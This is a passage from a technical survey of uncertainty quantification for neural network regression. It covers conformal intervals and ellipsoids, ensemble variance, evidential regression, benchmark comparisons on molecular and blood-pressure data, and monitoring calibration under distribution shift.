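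In another experiment, features from a PaiNN network with random weights replaced the learned features. The best result for U₀ was −3.12, which was worse than the mixture's −3.46 but better than the result of any jointly trained network. Part of the method's success therefore comes from fitting the variance on held-out data, which helps even without features learned for the task.

The mixture needed few held-out examples to fit the variance. With only 200 molecules, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, it still had a better NLL than the rescaled, jointly trained networks for another of the energies, U. But the standard procedure also used the 10,000 held-out molecules to decide when to stop training the mean.

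All of these experiments predicted one quantity at a time, so they don't test whether new heads can repair correlations.

### Conformal intervals

Split conformal prediction also uses held-out data, but it guarantees coverage at a chosen level without assuming a particular error distribution. With 999 held-out runway images, for example, the method divides each absolute residual by its predicted standard deviation and takes the 950th smallest of these scores as q. The interval for a new image extends q predicted standard deviations to each side of the predicted mean.

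If the new image comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks. It has a 95% chance of ranking among the lowest 950, so the interval contains the target with that probability. For coverage of 1 − α with n held-out examples, q is the score with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

The guarantee holds on average over inputs and possible held-out sets. For a single set of 999 images, the actual coverage typically differs from 95% by about 0.7 percentage points. Coverage can vary much more between inputs. If the network predicts a standard deviation of 2.236 for every image, q is 2.21, and the 95% intervals again contain only 90% of the hazy targets.

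*CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) explains that, without further assumptions, guaranteeing the right coverage at every input would require infinitely wide intervals. It aims for approximate coverage by combining separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, each multiplied by its own factor. Scaling the two parts separately can change how inputs rank by interval width. Suppose the aleatoric and epistemic parts are 3 and 1 for one image and 1 and 2.5 for another. The first image has the wider interval when both factors are 1, but the second does when the epistemic factor is raised to 2.

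On 17 datasets, the combined intervals were on average 28.3% and 17.5% narrower than intervals based on each part alone, at about the same coverage. The main experiments used the same data to choose the balance between the factors and to calibrate the intervals, so the formal guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

Jordahn and colleagues compared their heads with conformal intervals at the 90% level, averaging over their 13 tasks. Constant-width conformal intervals covered 89.9% of the targets. The single head that read all layers covered 89.4% at the same average width, while the mixture covered 94.3% with intervals 40% wider. They also ranked the methods by interval score, which at the 90% level is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the target falls outside it. The single head ranked best overall, although it had often done worse than the mixture on NLL. At the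 highest level, 99%, its intervals were too narrow and covered 96.9% of the targets.

### Conformal ellipsoids

For several outputs, the choice of score determines the shape of the region. *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression* (2025) describes the length of the residual as a standard choice. With two outputs, this score gives a circle of the same size for every image, while the Mahalanobis distance gives an ellipse whose size and tilt follow the predicted covariance. With more than two outputs, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid.

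The conformal step still fits only one number, so it can't correct the ellipse's shape. For the two runway corners with an error correlation of 0.9, these regions all have at least 95% coverage:

| Region | Area (square pixels) |
|---|---|
| Ellipse from the correct covariance | 8.2 |
| Rectangle from two 97.5% intervals | 20.1 |
| Conformal circle from a predicted correlation of zero | 23.3 |

The circle has the promised coverage but nearly three times the area of the correct ellipse.

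*Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction* describes how to learn an input-dependent covariance, either together with the mean or on top of a frozen network. The resulting prediction ellipsoids approach the right coverage at every input as the amount of data grows, provided that the estimates of the mean and covariance converge to the truth and the noise is one fixed distribution that the input only stretches and rotates. On eight real datasets, this method had the smallest estimated average deviation from 90% coverage at individual inputs. It can also handle held-out examples with missing outputs, but the guarantee then doesn't extend to the full set of outputs. With values missing at random, coverage of the full set fell to about 81% on two of the datasets.

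Many users need a quantity calculated from the outputs, such as the runway's apparent width. In *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026), Fisher, Herbst and colleagues studied this problem for materials, where energy differences are often more accurate than the energies themselves because the errors cancel. They built ellipsoids from the covariances of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts correlated quantities, and carried them through to properties such as stiffness. For two similar silicon crystals, the resulting regions stretched nearly along the diagonal because the errors were shared. Separate intervals either missed too many true values or included too much empty space.

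Projecting an ellipsoid onto a single quantity gives an interval that covers the true value at least as often as the ellipsoid does, but the interval can be wider than necessary. A 95% ellipse for two Gaussian outputs extends 2.45 standard deviations in any direction, so its projection onto one quantity has 98.6% coverage. With 100 outputs, the projection extends about 11 standard deviations. Fisher and colleagues worked with around 100 dimensions and developed alternative criteria, based on the coverage of individual components, to avoid such large regions. When the quantity of interest is known in advance, calibrating its residuals directly gives a tighter interval.

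Other recent work changes the shape of the region or how the data are used. *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction* (2026) replaces ellipsoids with regions that adapt to the density of the residuals. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) notes that a single connected region is inefficient when the true distribution has several peaks, as it might if a network can't tell a runway from a taxiway. *Approximate full-conformal multi-task regression with reproducing kernels* (2026) approximates ellipsoidal regions for full conformal prediction, which needs no separate calibration data.

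### Calibration on 22 drug datasets

Small datasets make it hard to tell which correction works best. In *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026) studied this with 22 datasets, nine of them regression tasks. The datasets cover how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes drugs, and whether the drugs are toxic. The researchers compared eleven methods, setting aside about 20% of the training data for calibration and keeping similar molecules together.

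The correction depended on what each method supplied. Methods that predicted only a mean got a constant variance, estimated from the held-out residuals. Methods that estimated the total uncertainty got a scale factor. For those that measured only the disagreement among several predictions, Fredsgaard and colleagues added a constant noise variance. Adding a constant reduces the relative differences between variances. If the disagreement has a variance of 0.1 for one molecule and 0.9 for another, adding a noise variance of 4 gives 4.1 and 4.9, whereas a scale factor would keep the second nine times as large as the first. Neither correction changes which molecule has the larger variance.

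Fredsgaard and colleagues ranked methods by their 90% interval score on nine regression datasets. An ensemble of networks with dropout had the best average rank, 2.67. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, averaged 3.56 with a constant variance, while a single neural network with a constant variance came last at 10.33. Accurate predicted means can therefore compensate for a very simple variance. With so few datasets, the ensemble's lead over LightGBM and five other methods was not statistically significant.

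Every evaluation was repeated with ten divisions of the molecules, five random starting points and five test folds. A single test fold with one starting point gave the same leader on interval score only 39.2% of the time. For the same number of test scores, using all five folds gave a more stable ranking than repeating one fold with five starting points.

Jordahn and colleagues used one fixed data split for each of their 13 main tasks and varied only the starting point. Their QM9 test set is large, so the gap of about 0.5 between the new heads and the best jointly trained network on U₀ is unlikely to depend on the split. A gap of 0.02, like the one for the orbital energy, might not hold with a different split.

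## Ensembles and inputs unlike the training data

Recalibration matches the predicted variances to the errors on held-out data, but it can't account for kinds of input that those data lack. An ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, gives some information about such inputs. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where training examples were plentiful and to differ elsewhere, so researchers use the spread of the predictions to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

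### Adding the variances and the disagreement

Suppose M networks each predict a mean μₘ and a variance vₘ. The usual combined prediction is an equal mixture of their distributions. Its mean is the average of the means, μ̄, and its variance is

v = average of vₘ + average of (μₘ − μ̄)²

The first term is the average predicted variance and the second is the variance of the means. For the runway corner, three networks might predict:

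| Network | Horizontal mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 308 | 3 |
| 2 | 310 | 4 |
| 3 | 312 | 5 |
| Average | 310 | 4 |

The means differ from their average by −2, 0 and 2, so their variance is (4 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 2.67. The total is 6.67, or a standard deviation of 2.6 pixels.

With several outputs, the formula becomes

Σ = average of Σₘ + average of (μₘ − μ̄)(μₘ − μ̄)ᵀ

Suppose the three networks predict vertical positions of 203, 204 and 205, and their covariance matrices average to one with variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 1.2. The disagreement between their predictions adds 2.67 and 0.67 to the variances and 1.33 to the covariance. The total covariance matrix then has variances of 6.67 and 1.67 and a covariance of 2.53, so the correlation rises from 0.6 to 0.76.

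### Shared mistakes

The squared error of an ensemble's averaged prediction is never larger than the average squared error of its members. If the true position is 314, the three networks have squared errors of 36, 16 and 4, which average 18.67, while their combined prediction of 310 has a squared error of 16. The reduction of 2.67 equals the variance of the networks' means, and this equality holds for any ensemble and any target. The variance therefore measures how much averaging reduces the squared error, not how much error remains. Here the remaining squared error is six times the variance because all three networks placed the corner too far left.

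Members often make the same mistake because they have the same design and the same training data. Suppose five networks share an error b, and each also has an independent error with a variance of 1. The table leaves out noise in the target:

| Shared error b (pixels) | Expected squared error of one network | Expected squared error of the average | Expected variance of the means |
|---|---|---|---|
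| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 |

The disagreement is the same in both rows, but it is four times too large when the errors are independent and more than eleven times too small when the networks share a 3-pixel error. *Neural network potentials for chemistry*, a review of networks that predict molecular energies, notes that ensembles in that field are often overconfident, as in the second row.

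Variance heads can account for an error that all ensemble members share on inputs like the training data, because they learn from residuals that contain it. Training provides no such residuals for unfamiliar kinds of input, so the predicted variances may leave out the shared error there.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested how well 17 methods estimate the separate parts of uncertainty. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated artificial targets, so they could calculate which true functions remained plausible given the training data. Under squared error, the expected loss of a prediction is then the sum of the noise variance, the variance of the plausible functions, and the squared distance between the prediction and the average of those functions. Most methods tracked the variance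 of the plausible functions more closely than the sum of that variance and the squared distance, so they missed the network's own bias.

### One network that predicts its own ignorance

Training and running several networks is expensive. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) proposed to get both kinds of uncertainty from a single network. Instead of one mean and one variance, the network predicts a distribution over possible means and variances, called a normal-inverse-gamma distribution. It has four parameters. The central estimate is γ, α and β describe the plausible noise variances, and ν acts like a number of imaginary measurements of the mean. The two parts of the uncertainty are

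aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)

epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

Averaging over the possible means and variances gives the target a Student's t-distribution, which resembles a Gaussian with heavier tails. The training loss is the NLL of this distribution plus a penalty, λ|y − γ|(2ν + α), which discourages a large ν where the residual is large.

The difficulty is that the t-distribution has only three parameters, while the network outputs four. Different combinations of ν and β therefore give the same prediction. With α = 3, for instance, all of these have exactly the same likelihood for every possible target:

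| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 11 | 11 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 6 |

The data can determine the total variance but not how it divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) showed in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* that the penalty doesn't determine the split either, because it favours an ever smaller ν. In practice, the value of ν depends on how training proceeds. Large residuals early in training reduce ν quickly, so regions that the network is slow to fit end up with a high epistemic variance.

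Meinert and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments 50 times, using 1,000 points from y = x³ with added noise of standard deviation 3. As in the original paper, the epistemic uncertainty rose outside the training data. But the estimated noise standard deviation peaked at about 0.7. The width of the t-distribution was close to 3, so the network had learned the total uncertainty fairly well but divided it wrongly between noise and epistemic uncertainty. Meinert and colleagues call the method a heuristic whose epistemic values are meaningful only relative to one another.

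Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared the epistemic part with a reference, the spread of predictions from ordinary networks trained on many fresh datasets of the same size. They describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data, whose size depends on the researcher's choice of λ. Their theorem shows only that some values of λ give the wrong answer at some inputs, so it doesn't rule out a good choice. Their experiments are more damaging, because in a simulated classification task the predicted distributions stayed far from the reference at all six values of λ they tried. They report that a regression simulation also confirmed the theory. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adds that the epistemic part may not vanish even with unlimited data.

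The evidence for evidential regression mostly concerns the total variance or the ranking of inputs, which these criticisms largely do not affect. *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry* describes a comparison on catalyst data in which evidential regression with a single scale factor gave particularly trustworthy uncertainties compared with ensembles and dropout. Without such a correction, the results can be poor. In *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), the 90% intervals of an evidential baseline covered between 41% and 81% of the targets on one group of datasets. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) found that evidential networks also learn poorly in regions where their uncertainty is high, and proposed an extra penalty to correct this.

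*PRESCRIBE* (2025) describes a version for several outputs, based on the normal-inverse-Wishart distribution. Its epistemic covariance is the aleatoric covariance multiplied by a single number, so both have the same correlations. In an ensemble, the correlations can differ. In the three-network example, the noise has a correlation of 0.6, while the disagreement between the networks lies along a line and has a correlation of 1.

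### A comparison on molecules

*Uncertainty Calibration in Molecular Machine Learning* (Garain, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026) compared an evidential network with an ensemble of eight networks at predicting how far a molecule's electrons extend in space, using the QM9 dataset. The ensemble members had no variance heads, so the ensemble's variance came only from differences between their predictions.

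| | Evidential | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error before recalibration | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Calibration error after isotonic recalibration | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Sharpness score (lower is narrower) | 19.05 | 3.28 |

Both methods were underconfident. If the errors are Gaussian, an average coverage gap of 0.27 means that the standard deviations were about 2.6 times too large. Ensemble members with independent errors would produce the same factor. The targets in QM9 come from a fixed calculation and have practically no noise, so with eight independent members the variance of the means would be seven times the squared error of their average, which makes the standard deviation too large by a factor of √7, or about 2.6.

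The evidential network attributed most of its uncertainty to noise, although there was almost no noise. Garain and colleagues accept that this division of the uncertainty is arbitrary and base their analysis on the total uncertainty.

They also used the recalibrated variances to select reliable predictions, defined as those for which twice the predicted standard deviation was below 1. With the uncorrected evidential network, none of the 13,083 test molecules met this criterion. After recalibration, 3,307 did, and 2.6% of these had an error of 1 or more, compared with 12.4% of all the test molecules. With the recalibrated ensemble, only 37 molecules met the criterion. This favours the evidential network for selecting reliable predictions, but the threshold was arbitrary, and another could have given a different result.

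The second benchmark, WS22, tested only ensembles. Acrolein is a small molecule with two main shapes, *trans* and *cis*. Garain and colleagues trained eight networks on 45,000 *trans* geometries and tested them on new *trans* geometries, on *cis* ones, and on 20,000 shapes in between. The networks' disagreement and their errors were both much larger on the *cis* and in-between shapes. For energies, the calibration error was 0.11 on the new *trans* geometries and 0.10 on the in-between shapes, so the disagreement grew roughly in proportion to the errors. For forces, the calibration error was 0.37 on both. The best scale factor for the force standard deviations was 0.208, so they were almost five times too large.

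The correction mattered because chemists use such variances to decide which geometries need a computationally demanding quantum calculation. With the original force variances, only 3 geometries fell below the chosen uncertainty limit. After isotonic recalibration, 4,546 did, and 61 of those had errors above the limit. Garain and colleagues then retrained the networks on either 10,045 uncertain geometries or the 5,499 left after removing these 4,546. The energy errors on a separate region were 0.26 and 0.23 kcal/mol respectively, so including the 4,546 geometries did not reduce the error. A random selection of 5,499 would have been a useful comparison, since it might have done as well.

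### A comparison on blood pressure

QUMPHY, a European project on medical measurement, compared eight uncertainty methods on two tasks, and seven of the eight apply to regression. In QUMPHY's *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026), the regression task was to estimate blood pressure from ten seconds of an optical pulse signal. In one version, every patient contributed data to the training, calibration and test sets. These are some of the results for systolic pressure with the larger of two networks:

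| Method | CRPS (mmHg) | ENCE | Coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance network | 6.63 | 13.3% | 0.016 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5.99 | 6.2% | 0.008 |
| Ensemble | 6.18 | 10.3% | 0.013 |
| Ensemble, isotonic recalibration | 6.16 | 8.4% | 0.002 |
| Quantile regression, one scale factor | 6.71 | 2.7% | 0.005 |

Dropout had the best CRPS, largely because its means were the most accurate. Their average error was 8.4 mmHg, compared with 9.4 for quantile regression, which predicts the ends of an interval directly. Quantile regression had the best ENCE, which does not measure how accurate the means are.

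In the other version, the test patients were new to the network. The recalibration used 45 patients and the test used 144 others. The next table shows what recalibration did to ENCE in both versions, and to the coverage of intervals that should contain 68% of the targets:

| Method and correction | ENCE, same patients | ENCE, new patients | Coverage, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance network, conformal | 13.3% → 7.3% | 10.9% → 23.1% | 65% → 59% |
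| Ensemble, one scale factor | 10.3% → 8.2% | 4.1% → 10.7% | 68% → 63% |
| Quantile regression, conformal | 13.9% → 9.3% | 9.9% → 17.3% | 65% → 61% |

The corrections helped on familiar patients but did harm on new ones. QUMPHY suggests that the calibration and test patients were too different, but can't rule out a fault in its implementation. Chance may explain much of the harm. The calibration set had 16,200 recordings, but recordings from the same patient resemble each other. If each patient counted as little more than one independent example, a scale factor would typically be off by about 10%. The ensemble's correction was off by a similar amount, making its standard deviations about 9% too small.

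### Feeding a prediction back to the network

Foglia and colleagues (2025) propose a different way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. They train a network on inputs that each have two independent targets. The network first predicts a distribution for one target from the input alone. It then receives that target as an extra input and predicts the other. After training, it receives its own first prediction as the extra input instead of the target.

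Suppose a network can't distinguish two equally common kinds of image, with the corner at 308 in one and 312 in the other, and the noise variance is 4. Before seeing any measurement of the corner, its calibrated prediction has a mean of 310 and a variance of 8. If the network is then given one measurement, 314, the image is almost certainly of the second kind, and the predicted mean for another measurement should move to 311.9. A network that could already distinguish the images should keep its prediction unchanged, because the noise in the two measurements is independent.

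The covariance of the two predictions measures this dependence. To estimate it, Foglia and colleagues draw several values yₖ from the first prediction, feed each one back, and calculate

covariance ≈ average of yₖ μ(x | yₖ) − μ(x)²

where μ(x | yₖ) is the second predicted mean. In the example, the covariance is 4, the variance of the two true positions. Subtracting it from the total of 8 leaves the noise variance of 4.

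The proof requires the network to be calibrated for pairs, meaning that among all inputs with the same prediction, the pairs of targets follow the predicted joint distribution. Foglia and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed on inputs unlike the training data. They argue that a high covariance there is still a sign of ignorance, since independent measurements can't produce it. However, a low covariance there would not be evidence of safety.

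They tested the method on the noise of drone propellers, leaving out all propellers with a given number of blades. R² is the share of the variation in the targets that the predictions explain:

| Propeller left out | R², training | R², test | Covariance, training | Covariance, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blades | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.026 | 0.040 |
| 2 blades | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.024 | 0.056 |

The covariance rose more for the harder case, the two-bladed propeller, which lies at the edge of the range of two to five blades. But it only slightly more than doubled, while the unexplained share of the variation rose nearly eightfold, from 3% to 23%. In a wind-tunnel experiment with an air speed below any in the training data, the covariance rose about twelvefold on average but varied greatly between five runs. The method seems useful as a warning but much less reliable as a measure of the size of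 the errors.

*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) adds a variance to a network's output without a second target or retraining, and leaves the predictions unchanged. The variance grows as the network's internal activations move away from those it produced on the training data. Because the method fits this variance to the activations instead of the targets, users still have to check its size against real errors. The method also treats the neurons as independent, which discards information about how their uncertainties vary together.

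### Why calibration doesn't carry over

A calibrated variance equals the average squared error over the inputs that receive the same prediction, so it depends on how common each kind of input is. The network that predicts a variance of 5 for every runway image is variance-calibrated only if clear and hazy images, with error variances of 1 and 9, are equally common. At an airport where 90% of the images are hazy, the network's error variance on each kind of image is unchanged, but the average squared error rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2, and coverage of the 95% intervals falls from 92.8% to 87%.

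Correlations can shift even when the variances stay right. Suppose the errors of two runway corners each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 in half of the images and −0.9 in the other half. A network that always predicts a correlation of zero is then covariance-calibrated. If the first kind makes up 90% of the images somewhere else, the average correlation there is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.72:

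| Quantity | Predicted variance | Variance, original mix | Variance, new mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either corner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 3.44 |
| Difference | 2 | 2 | 0.56 |

Every test of a single corner would still pass at the new location, but 95% intervals for the sum would contain the true sum only 86% of the time.

A network that predicted the right covariance for each kind of image would stay calibrated if the mix of images changed. It could still fail if the errors for a given kind of image changed, for example because a new camera adds noise or snow hides the markings that the network relies on. A correction learned from the old images contains no information about such changes. The conformal guarantee also no longer holds, because it assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

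### Monitoring after deployment

An operator can't measure calibration until the true targets arrive, but can watch the inputs and the ensemble's disagreement for unusual values in the meantime. Once the targets arrive, the operator can use the running scores that Valentin recommends to detect a change in coverage. To test for a drop from 95% to 87%, the operator multiplies the score by 0.87 / 0.95 = 0.92 for each target inside its interval and by 0.13 / 0.05 = 2.6 for each target outside. If coverage has fallen to 87%, the score reaches the alarm level of 20 after roughly 65 independent images.

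Coverage monitors for the individual corners would not detect the change in correlation. To detect it, the operator would also have to track the average product of the two standardised residuals, which would move from 0 to 0.72, or about four standard errors with 80 images. Tracking the average residual would reveal a new bias in the mean.

The targets that arrive must also be representative. In the molecular example, chemists would run quantum calculations only for geometries above the uncertainty limit, so they would never discover the 61 large errors among the 4,546 geometries below it. To find such errors, they would also need calculations for a random sample of the geometries below the limit. Since only 1.3% of these had large errors, a sample of 100 would contain none about a quarter of the time.
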